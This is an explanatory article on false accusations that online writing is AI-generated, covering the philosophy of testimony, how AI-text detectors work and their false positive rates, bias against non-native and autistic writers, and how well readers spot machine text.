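# False accusations of AI authorship and their cost to human testimony online

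## What an accusation of machine authorship does to testimony

An accusation of machine authorship is a claim, by a person or a program, that a text, image or recording presented as human-made came from artificial intelligence (AI). Such accusations spread after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that writes fluent prose. Their targets include student essays, short stories, news photographs and anonymous complaints about employers. Many of the accusations are correct. When one is wrong, readers trust the accused person less, and they may lose true information that nobody else was offering them. How much that loss of information matters depends on how much people rely on each other's word.

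People rely on testimony for nearly everything. Philosophers use the word for a person's report that something is so, offered to others as a reason to believe it. In this sense, a passer-by who points the way to the station is testifying, and so is a mother who tells her son what day he was born. His birth certificate is also testimony, in written form. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume wrote that no kind of reasoning is "more common, more useful, and even necessary to human life" than reasoning from testimony. Gelfert (2018) quotes the line in *Testimony* and adds that most philosophers agree that testimony is important. They disagree about how and when a hearer learns from it.

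### Trusting a stranger's word

Thomas Reid, a contemporary of Hume's, held that a hearer may believe what a speaker says unless something indicates that it is false or unlikely to be true. Among modern philosophers, C. A. J. Coady and Tyler Burge have defended versions of this presumptive right. Burge puts other people's word on a level with perception and memory, which people trust without first demanding proof that they work. *Testimonial monitoring and the redundancy challenge* (Herbert, 2025) discusses Burge's principle at length.

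Coady considers what happens to someone who refuses to trust testimony by default. To check that Alice usually tells the truth, they might need Bill's word, then Carly's word for Bill, and so on in a circle or without end. Otherwise they would have to confirm the facts of history and medicine personally, and no one has time for that. *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives an example that also supports trusting by default. A traveller new to a country asks someone on the street where her hotel is and is told it is three blocks down the road. She knows nothing about her informant, but she still seems right to start walking.

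The stricter tradition goes back to Hume and holds that a hearer needs positive reasons to think a speaker reliable before believing anything they say. One of its stock examples is a reader who comes across an anonymous blogger on an arbitrary website and has no particular grounds for doubt. On Reid's view, the reader may believe whatever the blogger reports. Elizabeth Fricker's *Against Gullibility* (1994) called this presumptive right "an epistemic charter for the gullible and undiscriminating".

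Fricker holds that a hearer must always assess the speaker, but she dismisses as absurd the idea of vetting people as a security service would. By assessment she means staying alert to signs of untrustworthiness, often unconsciously. She divides trustworthiness into sincerity and competence. A hearer may assume that a speaker is sincere until there are signs otherwise, but may assume competence only on matters that people nearly always get right, such as what they had for breakfast or where they work. On harder subjects, the hearer needs to know something about the particular speaker.

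In practice, the two camps would accept many of the same ordinary reports, and both would withhold belief from a report that showed a sign of trouble. An accusation of machine authorship is such a sign. For a follower of Reid, it is a reason for doubt that may remove the reader's right to believe the report. It may be worse for a follower of Elizabeth Fricker, because Fricker expects insincerity to show in tone of voice and manner. A written post conveys manner almost entirely through its prose, so if a machine wrote the prose, the reader has little left to assess.

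But the accusation is also just a stranger's assertion. A reader who believes "a chatbot wrote this" on the accuser's word alone gives the accuser the same trust she withdraws from the author. The presumptive right covers both of them, so it leaves her with one stranger's word against another's. The accuser does poorly on Fricker's test, because identifying who wrote someone else's paragraph is not something people nearly always get right.

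Herbert doubts that monitoring speakers adds much. He cites a review of lie-detection research, covering 384 samples, in which people judging others in real time scored within a few points of 50%, about what guessing would achieve. He argues that believing people mostly works because most people are honest. He compares it to drawing blindfolded from a jar of 100 marbles, 90 of them red. Someone who just wants mostly red marbles doesn't need to inspect each one. In his view, people are honest largely because liars feel shame, meet with resentment and may lose standing in their community.

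There is good reason for suspicion here, because neither shame nor the risk of losing standing restrains an account set up to post machine-written stories by the hundred. Herbert himself says that the reliability of a way of forming beliefs depends on the environment, as eyesight depends on the absence of fog. If fabricated stories become common enough in some part of the web, the share of true ones there will be too low to support his reason for trusting strangers.

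### Wording, witness and truth

Suppose a nurse on a surgical ward finishes a night shift on which she and one colleague looked after thirty patients. This staffing level is unsafe, and it happens three nights a week. She hurriedly types an account and asks a chatbot to improve the grammar and make the order clearer. She agrees with every sentence of the result and posts it anonymously to a local forum, where the first reply is "ChatGPT wrote this."

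That reply conflates who wrote the words, whether a real witness stands behind them, and whether the report is true. In the nurse's case, the wording is partly a machine's, though the witness is real and the report is true. The accuser is partly right about the wording, but other readers will take the remark to mean that the witness is fake and the report false.

Knowing who wrote a post also doesn't establish whether it is true. A person can type a lie unaided, and a campaign group with no witness could have a language model write up staffing figures from public records that might be correct. On Elizabeth Fricker's analysis, the nurse is a trustworthy source on staffing, because she believes what she posted and people rarely get wrong where they work or who was on shift last night. Whether two nurses for thirty patients is unsafe takes more judgement, so a reader might reasonably want to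 know her training. The chatbot's help with her grammar doesn't affect any of this.

Philosophers who defend the Assurance View, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it, would say the nurse's polished post is still hers. They hold that telling someone something means inviting that person's trust and vouching for the claim. The nurse vouched for the text when she read it, agreed with it and posted it, much as a minister vouches for a speech that an aide drafted. Critics doubt that vouching adds any justification for believing a claim, since an eavesdropper who hears the same words learns just as much. Even if they are right, asking who vouched for a report is still a good way to tell whose it is.

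Machine wording is still some evidence that a witness was invented, because someone making up a nurse's story will probably use a chatbot, which is quicker than writing it themselves. That evidence gets weaker as more honest people, including real nurses, use chatbots too. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Pew Research Center, a US polling and research institute, reports that around half of American adults use chatbots and 24% use one daily.

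Polishing can also change the content of the nurse's post. A chatbot may turn "three nights a week" into "night after night", or add a plausible near miss that never happened, and she may not notice. The wording then does affect whether the report is true, but only in particular sentences, and a reader who asked her about those would learn more than one who dismissed the post.

### Is a false accusation an injustice?

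The best-known account of wrongful disbelief is "Testimonial Injustice", the opening chapter of Miranda Fricker's *Epistemic Injustice* (2007). It describes a speaker who receives less credibility than she deserves because of the hearer's prejudice. Most false accusations of machine authorship fit this account poorly, though they look like obvious instances of it.

A message suffers a credibility discount when its audience believes it less because they suspect that a machine wrote it. According to *Norms of Credibility* (2018), a speaker suffers a credibility deficit when a hearer gives her less credence than the evidence that she is telling the truth supports. A discount need not be a deficit. On a forum flooded with fabricated stories, a reader who gives an unsigned, machine-polished post only modest credence may be judging the evidence correctly. An honest nurse who wrote such a post would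 then lose out, even though the reader made no mistake in reasoning.

The other difficulty is that, by Miranda Fricker's definition, testimonial injustice occurs "if and only if" a speaker's credibility deficit comes from identity prejudice, a prejudice against the speaker as a member of some social group. McWilliams's *Testimonial Injustice and the Nature of Epistemic Injustice* explains that Fricker regards each instance as both a moral and an intellectual failing. An accuser who weighed the evidence he had and got it wrong has neither failing. One who accused a nurse after only glancing at two em dashes is at fault for carelessness, but he has not shown prejudice against nurses.

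Fricker's account still has some room for the falsely accused writer. She distinguishes systematic injustice, which follows a person through many parts of life, from incidental injustice, such as when a panel of journal referees is prejudiced against a certain research method. A fixed hostility to a certain prose style is similar. *Epistemic Injustice in Philosophy* (2021) separates identity-based from content-based testimonial injustice and describes how a way of talking can become associated with a social group. If readers come to hear the careful, formal English of second-language speakers as "chatbot English", hostility to the style falls on that group, whatever the accuser had in mind. Fricker's account applies most clearly when the accuser thinks that someone like the writer could not have written so well.

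Some of Fricker's critics would drop the requirement of prejudice and place the wrong in the interference with a person's capacity to give knowledge to others. On that view, the nurse suffers an injustice even if the accuser is honest. This explains why the mistake seems worse than an ordinary misjudgement, but it makes it hard to say what a careful reader should have done differently. It seems better to treat harm and blame separately, since the harm to the nurse is the same whoever causes it, while blame depends on how the accuser came to the claim.

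In their conversation about epistemic injustice, Fricker and the philosopher Stephen Law discuss its most severe form, silencing, in which a speaker is given so little credibility that it is as if she had not spoken. People who call the nurse a liar still accept that she made a claim and may feel obliged to show where it is false, but those who call her post machine-made often feel no such obligation because they think nobody made a claim.

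### Two kinds of error, and how common machine text is

People who sort human from machine work, by eye or with a detector (software that estimates whether a text was machine-written), can make two kinds of error. A false positive is human work wrongly labelled machine-made, and the false positive rate is the share of human works that receive that label. A false negative is machine-made work that passes as human. A false positive may lead readers to disregard a real witness, while a false negative lets an invented witness pass as real. People who become quicker to suspect machine authorship will usually make more false positives and fewer false negatives.

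A label's reliability also depends on the base rate, the share of items in a given setting that are machine-made. On a forum where nearly everyone writes their own posts, even a careful accuser will wrongly accuse many people, because there are so many human posts to misjudge. The same accuser will mostly be right on a site full of generated pages.

The nurse's post shows a weakness in these terms. "Machine-made" is partly true of her wording but false of her as a witness, so whether it is a false positive depends on which one the label describes. Detectors assess only the wording, and imperfectly. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) warn in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* that "any given flag supports a much narrower claim than latent authorship".

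Their paper also estimates how common machine text is on the web. They sampled 5.1 million pages covering 2019 to August 2026 from Common Crawl, a public archive that regularly scans the web. They used two detectors and corrected statistically for the errors of each. They estimate that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that a language model had generated or edited, against almost none before 2022. Among English-only pages, the share was 32.8%. The increase has sped up from 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025 to 8.1 points a year since.

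Other counts differ, mostly because they count different things:

| Source | What was counted | Share with machine-written text |
|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All pages with at least 500 characters of text, August 2026 | about 24% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English-language pages, July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | The same, only pages dated after ChatGPT's release | over a third |

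Bestvater and colleagues used one detector and reported the share of pages with significant signs of AI authorship, without the corrections that Visokay and colleagues made. Their figure for newer pages is based on limited data because only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date, according to the Pew Research Center's notes on method, and those pages are not a random subset. The marketing firm Graphite looked only at new articles and listicles in English and found that mainly machine-written ones have made up about half of the total since early 2025, according to Axios's *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026). *AI Writing on Social Media Is Associated with Greater Engagement and Productivity* (Wu, Ng and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that AI generated more than 40% of long posts on LinkedIn.

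A reader who has grown suspicious since 2022 has reason to be, but suspicion also takes little effort. *What It Now Takes to Establish a Fact* (Schellmann and Kshirsagar, 2026) points out that faking gets cheaper while checking stays slow and expensive, and that dismissing something true is "nearly free". This gives wrongdoers what researchers call the liar's dividend, the ability to dismiss real evidence as fake.

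However, none of these figures is a base rate for testimony. Visokay and colleagues include edited text, so the nurse's post counts towards the 24% just as a post by a wholly invented nurse would. Most web pages are also not first-hand accounts. The share varies by domain too, at 29.5% on .com addresses, 5.8% on .gov and 6.1% on .edu.

The closest thing to a count of machine-written personal testimony comes from Reddit, a site of topic-based forums. La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025), in *Machines in the Crowd?*, examined 51 of its forums from 2022 to 2024. The share of comments that were machine-written peaked at 8.46% in a forum for teenagers and never passed 1.28% in the main politics forum. It was minimal in the forums on suicide and mental health, where people mostly write about their own lives. These figures are low partly because La Cava and colleagues ignored short comments and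 counted only the surest detections. The data also end in December 2024, before much of the growth that Visokay and colleagues measured.

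## What AI-text detectors get wrong, and for whom

Anyone who suspects that a chatbot wrote a stranger's post can paste the text into a detector and get a percentage within seconds. The percentage looks like a measurement, and the author has only their word to dispute it. But detectors vary widely in reliability. On text people wrote before ChatGPT existed, some make almost no mistakes and others flag nearly everything as AI-written.

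### How a detector reaches a verdict

The older kind of detector measures how predictable the wording is. A language model gives a probability to every word that could come next: after "the ambulance took her to the", "hospital" is likely and "lighthouse" is not. The detector passes a text through such a model, notes the probability of each word that actually appears, and combines these into a single figure called perplexity. For a text of N words,

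perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

where p₁ is the probability of the first word, p₂ that of the second word given the first, and so on. If every word had a one-in-ten chance, the perplexity would be 10. If every word had a one-in-a-hundred chance, it would be 100. Chatbots compose by choosing likely words, so their text tends to score low.

Detectors that measure perplexity usually also measure burstiness, which is how much a text varies from sentence to sentence. Some tools compute it from sentence lengths, others from how predictable each sentence is. Human writing tends to vary more than chatbot writing, but plenty of people's writing doesn't. Someone who uses a modest vocabulary and sentences of similar length and predictability will score much as a chatbot does, so the calculation can't tell them apart.

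Trained classifiers have largely replaced these formulas. A developer trains a neural network on many texts of known origin, and the network learns which cues separate human writing from machine writing. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that studies AI trends, the commercial detector Pangram is a trained classifier that doesn't use perplexity. Its developer also uses "hard-negative mining", finding human texts that the network mislabels as AI-written and training it on them again. Originality.ai is another trained classifier, while GPTZero, one of the best-known tools, still relies on perplexity and burstiness.

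*Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) argues that trained classifiers mostly respond to how typical a text looks to a language model, as formula-based detectors do. If so, no redesign can fully remove the bias against people whose writing looks typical, because the detection and the bias come from the same signal. How many people a given tool wrongly flags also depends on its threshold.

AI-text detectors score a text and label it "AI" if the score is above a chosen threshold. Lowering that threshold catches more machine text but also flags more human writing. Developers often run the tool on a collection of human writing and set the threshold so that it flags, say, 1% of it. The advertised 1% error rate applies to that collection and may not hold for other writing. Visokay and colleagues chose the threshold for a free version of Pangram this way for their count of machine text on the web, then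 tested it on 20,100 pages from before 2022, when almost nobody was publishing machine text. It flagged 1,593, about 8%. Across all their pre-2022 data, the rate was 4.5% for pages in English only and 28.5% for pages that mix English with another language. The errors were concentrated on particular websites, so page templates may have triggered many of them.

### The 2023 result on second-language essays

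*GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known study of unfairness in detectors. It tested seven widely used detectors on 91 essays written for TOEFL, an English proficiency exam, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. The TOEFL essays came from a Chinese educational forum. On average, the detectors flagged 61.2% of the TOEFL essays as AI-generated and 5.2% of the American ones. Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 89 (97.8%) were flagged by at least one detector and 18 by all seven. Those 18 had markedly lower perplexity than the rest.

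To test whether plain wording was the cause, the team asked ChatGPT to make the TOEFL essays' word choices sound more like a native speaker's. Perplexity rose, and the average share of essays flagged fell to 11.8%. They then had ChatGPT simplify the American essays, and the share flagged rose from 5.2% to 56.7%.

The TOEFL half of this experiment is more persuasive. A chatbot had simplified the American essays, so some of the new flags may have been correct. But detectors flagged the TOEFL essays *less* often after a chatbot had edited them, which is the opposite of what a detector should do.

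The team acknowledged that the samples were small. The two sets of essays also differed in more than native language, since one group was taking an exam and the other was in eighth grade. Most of the seven tools ran on GPT-2, a language model from 2019. OpenAI withdrew its own detector in July 2023, citing low accuracy, according to *AI for scientific integrity*. The 61% figure therefore comes from older tools that the leading vendors have moved on from, but some writers still cite it as if it were current. Anh Do, the founder of an education technology company, repeats it without a date in *AI detectors and the fairness gap*, a blog post for the Higher Education Policy Institute, a British think tank.

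### The paid tools in 2026

In June 2026 Epoch AI tested Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai on 495 passages of about 500 words each, all written before 2022 by 99 well-known bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none. Originality.ai flagged 19, of which 16 were fiction, about one in ten of the fiction passages tested. That rate is worrying because accusers have used detector scores against prizewinning short stories.

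Zero false positives in 495 passages does not prove that the tool never flags human writing. If the passages were independent, a tool that wrongly flags 0.6% of human work would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of flagging none of them, and five passages by the same author are not fully independent. Established authors are also unlikely to write like the non-native English writers Liang and colleagues worried about.

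Other teams have tried the same tools on different human writing from before ChatGPT. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026) used abstracts from a leading American science journal. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) used abstracts from four fields ranging from chemistry to theology. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) used applications to a public policy master's programme in the United States. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) used RAID, a public collection for testing detectors. Visokay and colleagues ran their old web pages through the paid Pangram as well as the free one.

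| Source | Human-written texts | Tool | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nakajima and Mizuno | 5,000 abstracts, 2009–2018 | Pangram | 1 |
| Visokay and colleagues | 20,100 web pages, 2019–2021 | Pangram | 2 |
| Karr and colleagues | 306 abstracts, 2013–2015 | Pangram and GPTZero | 0 each |
| *Synthetic Sources?* | 200 texts from RAID | Pangram and GPTZero | 0 each |
| Isley and colleagues | Admissions essays, 2020–2022 | Pangram | 0.1% at most |
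| Isley and colleagues | Admissions essays, 2020–2022 | GPTZero | 0.3% at most |

Both vendors advertise false positive rates below 1%, and on this material they are right. The web pages matter most here because they are closest to what ordinary people put online. The crawl includes the sites of a dog-walking service in Louisville and a Swedish rabbit breeder.

Karr and colleagues report results less favorable than the vendors' claims. Pangram flagged 14.9% and GPTZero 8.9% of abstracts from 2023 to 2025 that the team had not altered. Pangram's rate was 26.6% in theology and 2.1% in chemistry, and the team suspects that long words and academic vocabulary raise scores. But the same tools flagged none of the older abstracts, including those in theology, so style alone can hardly explain the gap, and many of the recent flags are probably correct.

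These good results hold for the verdict "AI". Pangram and GPTZero can also return "mixed", meaning partly human and partly machine, and that label is much less reliable. When Isley and colleagues counted "mixed" as a flag, Pangram flagged 2.8% of the essays submitted in 2022. The deadline that year fell one day after ChatGPT's release, so almost certainly none of the applicants had used it. The more someone writes, the more likely they are to be falsely flagged at least once. Each applicant wrote at least five essays, and 11.9% had at least one flagged.

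Because of this caution, the leading tools miss machine text. Nakajima and Mizuno had 23 language models rewrite abstracts, and Pangram labeled as fully human 6.5% of the rewrites by GPT-5 and 79.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, a newer model from Meta. When Epoch AI gave models five passages by an author to imitate, the three detectors missed between 10% and 18% of the results, and about a quarter or more in scientific writing. A "human" verdict therefore cannot rule out AI use, although an "AI" verdict from a good tool is strong evidence that a machine produced the wording. The tools also change. On 30 September 2026, Pangram retired the version that both teams tested.

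### Second-language writers since 2023

Bias against non-native writers has become hard to find in the best paid tools. Isley and colleagues found no sign of a difference in error rates between domestic and international applicants, or between applicants who had and had not submitted TOEFL or IELTS scores. The TOEFL takers resemble the people in the 2023 experiment, though applicants to a competitive master's programme probably write better English. The errors were also so rare that a modest gap would be easy to miss. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026), which concerns large-scale writing tests, also argues that carefully built detectors need not disadvantage non-native writers, but warns that some do.

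According to Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, Turnitin, which sells plagiarism and AI detection to universities, responded to the 2023 study by reporting a significant gap between native and non-native writers only for texts under 300 words, its recommended minimum length. This is a fair defence for essays but a poor one for online testimony, which is often shorter than that. A 300-word minimum excluded almost half of the nearly 60,000 Reddit posts that Chambers and Kelley examined, even though they had already removed the shortest posts.

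*Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) cites work by Stowe and colleagues in which sixteen detection systems labelled essays by learners of English as machine-written more often than other essays. It also raises the possibility that part of this apparent bias comes from the conditions in which learners often write, such as exams with set formats, since regimented writing may look machine-like whoever does it. The effect of writing in a second language also varies by language. In *Different Time, Different Language* (2026), essays by non-native writers of Czech were less predictable on average than those by native writers, the reverse of the English pattern.

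Free detectors can be much less reliable, and an accuser on a forum is unlikely to pay for one. Even Visokay and colleagues used free detectors for their 5.1 million pages, partly because of the cost of Pangram, a paid detector. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 free detectors on manuscripts that non-native writers had sent to Wordvice, an English editing service that employs one of the study's authors. On the 104,752 manuscripts from before 2023, false positive rates ranged from 0.0% to 100.0%. The four detectors that directly score word probabilities flagged almost every manuscript. Among the trained classifiers, MAGE flagged 16.7%, RADAR flagged 88.3%, and a detector that OpenAI released in 2019 flagged 93.1%.

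Park and colleagues warn that these absolute figures depend on how they converted the tools' scores to a common scale with one fixed threshold, so a rate of 100% partly reflects a badly placed cut-off. Careless users also encounter the tools with badly placed cut-offs, though. A free tool can have a rate near zero and still detect AI text poorly. Binoculars, which compares a text's perplexity with a benchmark from a second language model, flagged almost none of these manuscripts, but it also missed more than two-thirds of every model's rewrites in Nakajima and Mizuno's tests.

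The Wordvice data also include a version of each manuscript polished by a human editor. The company lets its editors use AI only to catch mechanical errors, not to rewrite. The content and the author stayed the same, so a detector should have scored both versions about the same. After editing, the share of manuscripts that MAGE flagged as AI-written fell from 16.7% to 7.6%, while the share flagged by another tool, Fast-DetectGPT, rose from 25.2% to 31.6%. A second-language author who pays for a careful human editor may attract more suspicion or less, depending on which tool the accuser uses.

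*BAID* (2025) compared four openly available detectors on human writing by different groups. For texts by African American writers, the tools' F1 scores, a combined measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.24 to 0.93. The best tool's scores by race ranged only from 0.78 to 0.93, so the choice of tool mattered more than the writer's group. In *False Positive Risk in AI Detection of L2 Academic Writing*, Za'rour and Altakhaineh (2026) took the papers of one second-language academic whose work detectors had repeatedly flagged and scored them for features such as stock phrases and constant formality. A simulated detector that looked for frequent features flagged 62% of the papers, and one that required three or more features together flagged 38%. The simulation explains how such a person could keep getting flagged, but because it covered only one author, it doesn't show how common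 that is.

### Autistic writers

Autistic people have reported similar treatment. Chambers and Kelley mention a professor who was accused of writing emails with AI and attributed the accusation to being autistic, and a student who thought chatbot prose resembled her own "formulaic" style. Clinical descriptions of autistic language include words like "formal", "repetitive" and "pedantic", which are also common complaints about chatbots.

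Chambers and Kelley gathered 59,947 Reddit posts, some from 13 forums meant for autistic people and the rest from 12 general forums where people tell similar long personal stories. The detector OpenAI released in 2019 flagged 1.9% of the likely-autistic posts and 1.5% of the others. After controlling for length, perplexity and other features, they found that the odds of a flag were about 25% higher for the likely-autistic group. Shorter posts were flagged more often, so they repeated the test on 33,216 posts, each cut to exactly 300 words. This time the detector flagged 1.7% of the likely-autistic posts and 1.2% of the others, and the odds were about 50% higher for the likely-autistic group.

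The main weakness is the detector, which OpenAI built to recognise GPT-2, a model that predates ChatGPT by three years. A small bias in it is weak evidence of bias in Pangram or GPTZero in 2026. It may still matter for free detection websites. When Chambers and Kelley tried one, it returned the same predictions and scores as OpenAI's old model, to the hundredth, so some sites may be running that model under another name.

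The grouping is also uncertain, since nobody verified a diagnosis and autistic people also post in general forums. Chambers and Kelley think this hides a larger gap, and mixing the groups would shrink a real difference. But the forums also differ in subject, which could push the figures either way. Low perplexity or burstiness, the usual explanation for high scores, does not fit here, because the likely-autistic posts were, if anything, slightly less predictable and more varied than the others.

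Park and colleagues appear to have used the same 2019 release, which flagged 93% of their academic manuscripts but less than 2% of these Reddit posts. Some of that difference comes from how each team handled the scores, but the kind of writing probably matters far more than which of the two groups of Reddit users wrote it.

### How many flags are wrong

A detector's false positive rate is the chance that it will flag text a person wrote themselves. Someone judging a flagged text needs to know what share of flags are wrong, which also depends on how much of the text being checked is AI-generated.

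Let b be the base rate, d the share of machine-written posts that the detector flags, and f the false positive rate. Among N posts there are N × b machine-written ones, so the detector makes N × b × d correct flags. The remaining N × (1 − b) posts are human, and it wrongly flags N × (1 − b) × f of them. N cancels, and the share of flags that are wrong is

(1 − b) × f ÷ [b × d + (1 − b) × f]

On a forum with 10,000 posts, 10% of them machine-written, a detector that catches 90% of machine text and wrongly flags 1% of human text would flag 900 of the 1,000 machine-written posts and 90 of the 9,000 human ones. About one in eleven of its 990 flags would be wrong. The other rows below keep the 90% detection rate and change the rest. The 0.02% false-positive rate is the one Nakajima and Mizuno measured for Pangram, and the 15% rate is slightly lower than MAGE's on the Wordvice manuscripts.

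| Base rate | False positive rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 900 | 90 | 9% |
| 10% | 15% | 900 | 1,350 | 60% |
| 1% | 1% | 90 | 99 | 52% |
| 1% | 15% | 90 | 1,485 | 94% |
| 1% | 0.02% | 90 | 2 | 2% |

La Cava and colleagues' counts on Reddit suggest that the low base rates are realistic for some places. Where 1% of texts are AI-written, a tool that wrongly flags one human author in a hundred produces more wrong flags than right ones.

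Vanderbilt University did a rougher version of this calculation. Turnitin had put its false positive rate at about 1%, and Vanderbilt had run some 75,000 papers through the tool in a year, which implied that around 750 had been wrongly flagged. The university then switched the detector off. This estimate is an upper limit because it treats every paper as human work, but the true figure would still have been in the hundreds unless most students were handing in machine-written papers.

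The same calculation can also show that few false accusations are likely. In 2026 NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, screened one track of submissions with Pangram and rejected 178 papers without review, 18.4% of the total, which implies about 970 submissions. If the 0.02% false positive rate measured on abstracts also holds for full papers, Pangram would be expected to wrongly flag fewer than one human-written paper.

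A detector's flags are more reliable when people test only posts they already suspect, because more of those posts are likely to be machine-written. If half of the tested posts are, a detector with a 1% false positive rate is wrong in only about 1% of its flags. This estimate is reasonable when the suspicion rests on something other than the prose, such as an account that is two days old. It is much less dependable when the reader disliked the even sentences and plain vocabulary, because those features make some detectors err. The false positive rate among the posts such a reader picks out will be higher than among posts in general.

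Using several detectors can make false accusations less likely or more likely. Visokay and colleagues found that the errors of two free tools of different design were unrelated on human text, so a flag from both is much less likely to be a mistake than a flag from one. An accuser who keeps trying tools until one returns "AI" is more likely to be wrong. Nakajima and Mizuno built 23 detectors that each wrongly flagged 1% of human abstracts, but 11.9% of the abstracts were flagged by at least one. Even good tools disagree. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) reports that GPTZero contradicted Pangram on 118 of 1,000 newspaper articles, and in 108 of those cases only Pangram had labelled the article AI.

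### When a person wrote it and a model edited it

The texts discussed so far were written entirely by a person or entirely by a machine. Many posts now combine human and machine writing, and it is unclear what a correct verdict on them would be.

Karr and colleagues asked Google's Gemini to improve the prose of published abstracts and make it sound more human. Pangram flagged 64% of the rewrites of abstracts from 2013 to 2015 and 80% of the rewrites of abstracts from 2023 to 2025. GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%. Pangram's 64% is a terrible false positive rate if a rewritten abstract still counts as its author's work, but a mediocre detection rate if it counts as machine text. Karr and colleagues report it both ways because the scores can't be used to determine which is right.

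A study of letters to a dermatology journal found the same pattern. Detectors classed 97% to 100% of the original letters as human but flagged 75% to 85% of them after ChatGPT had polished them, according to a summary by pathologists Du and Koga (2025) in *ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and AI detection*. Du and Koga object that the study used an American affiliation as a stand-in for native English, which is a shaky assumption in US medicine. Shue, Jairath and Hu (2025) reply in *Response to "ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and artificial intelligence detection"* that polishing raised the flag rate whatever the writers' language background. The paid tools' good record on unedited second-language writing is therefore only partly reassuring, since second-language writers have the most reason to ask a chatbot for help.

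Researchers and vendors define AI text differently. GPTZero's "AI written" category includes human text that a model rewrote. Visokay and colleagues also count edited pages as AI text, whereas Epoch AI treated a "mixed" result as a failure to detect, which made sense because none of its passages were mixed. These choices are all defensible, but someone who pastes a post into a detector and sees "AI" will rarely know which definition it used.

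The amount of editing also matters. Gemini was told to rewrite, so the figures above don't show what happens when a chatbot only fixes commas. The nurse's request for better grammar and a clearer order falls somewhere between the two.

People who set out to deceive can evade detectors. Karr and colleagues put the machine-written abstracts through a "humaniser", a program that rewords text to get past detectors, and Pangram and GPTZero then flagged fewer than 4% of them. The team tried only one such program and didn't check whether the rewording preserved the meaning. Still, someone who uses a chatbot openly is more likely to be flagged than a fabricator who also uses a humaniser.

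Testimony depends on there being a witness, and even an excellent detector of AI wording can be a poor judge of whether there is one. Imagine 10,000 posts, of which 100 are wholly invented by machines, 1,000 are real people's accounts that a chatbot polished, and 8,900 are unaided. Suppose the detector catches 90 of the inventions, flags polished accounts at the 64% rate above, and wrongly flags about two unaided posts. Of its roughly 732 flags, only about two are wrong if a flag means that AI shaped the wording, but about 642, or 88%, are wrong if it means that the post isn't a real person's account.

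## How readers treat writing they suspect

Most people who accuse a stranger online of using AI never use a detector. They reply because something in the prose bothers them. They have judged both that a machine wrote the text and that it deserves less belief. Researchers have tested both judgements, though mostly on profiles, articles and opinion pieces rather than first-hand reports.

### Telling human from machine by eye

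The largest early test, *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, 2022), predates ChatGPT. It reports six experiments in which 4,600 people read self-descriptions from job, dating and lodging sites and judged whether a person or a machine had written each one. The machine-written ones came from language models of the time, customised for the purpose. In the three main experiments, people were right 50% to 52% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. Paying them for correct answers didn't help (51.6%), and neither did telling them immediately whether each answer was right (51.2%).

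The reasons for the failure remain more relevant than the scores. Participants agreed with one another more often than chance, so they shared some ideas about machine writing, but many of those ideas were wrong. They took long words and unusual word pairs as signs of a machine, though most profiles with those features were written by people. They were 5% more likely to call a profile machine-written if it had grammatical problems, though such profiles were 15% less likely to be machine-written. Mentions of family and the word "I" made a profile seem human, but neither feature distinguished human profiles from machine-written ones. Nonsense and repetition were better guides, and a simple rule based on those alone would have been right 58.8% of the time.

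The team then used readers' earlier judgements to pick out machine-written profiles with the features that readers associate with humans. New readers judged 65.7% of these to be human, compared with 51.7% of the profiles that people had written. Someone inventing a witness can write to match readers' expectations of how a human sounds, which an honest writer has no reason to consider.

People with long experience of writing with chatbots get different results. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, hired nine native English speakers to judge whether non-fiction articles were written by people or machines. Half the articles came from American publications such as the Associated Press and the *New York Times*, and models from OpenAI and Anthropic generated the other half to match their titles. The four participants who did not write with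 chatbots caught 57% of the machine articles and wrongly flagged about half of the human ones, yet rated their confidence at 4 out of 5.

Five readers who often used chatbots for tasks such as editing and copywriting caught 93% of machine-written articles and wrongly flagged about 4% of human ones. They went on to judge 300 articles in all, some of which a model had reworded to disguise their origin. Their majority vote was wrong once, when it passed a machine-written article as human. Only the best commercial detector did as well. The readers had no training, and nobody told them which answers were right.

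The group was small, and Russell and colleagues had sought out its members. After one early participant did very well, they recruited four more people with similar backgrounds. Individually, the five were less accurate than their combined vote. One wrongly flagged 30% of the human articles in the batch where Claude, Anthropic's model, had written the rest. This person had never used Claude and relied heavily on vocabulary. Another missed 25 of 30 articles by a newer OpenAI model, then all 30 of a disguised batch. The vote corrected these errors, but the first person to reply to a forum post judges alone. Professional writers and editors had also produced the human articles, and Russell and colleagues make no claim about social media posts, which are usually shorter and rougher.

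### The em dash, "delve" and other cues

People without chatbot experience were suspicious of any "fancy" word or neutral tone, and they expected human writers to make fewer grammatical mistakes than machines. Frequent chatbot users knew that humans make more. They looked for words that models overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial", and for formulaic structures and vaguely optimistic conclusions. They also noticed that journalists repeatedly use "says" where a model tends to use "notes" or "explains".

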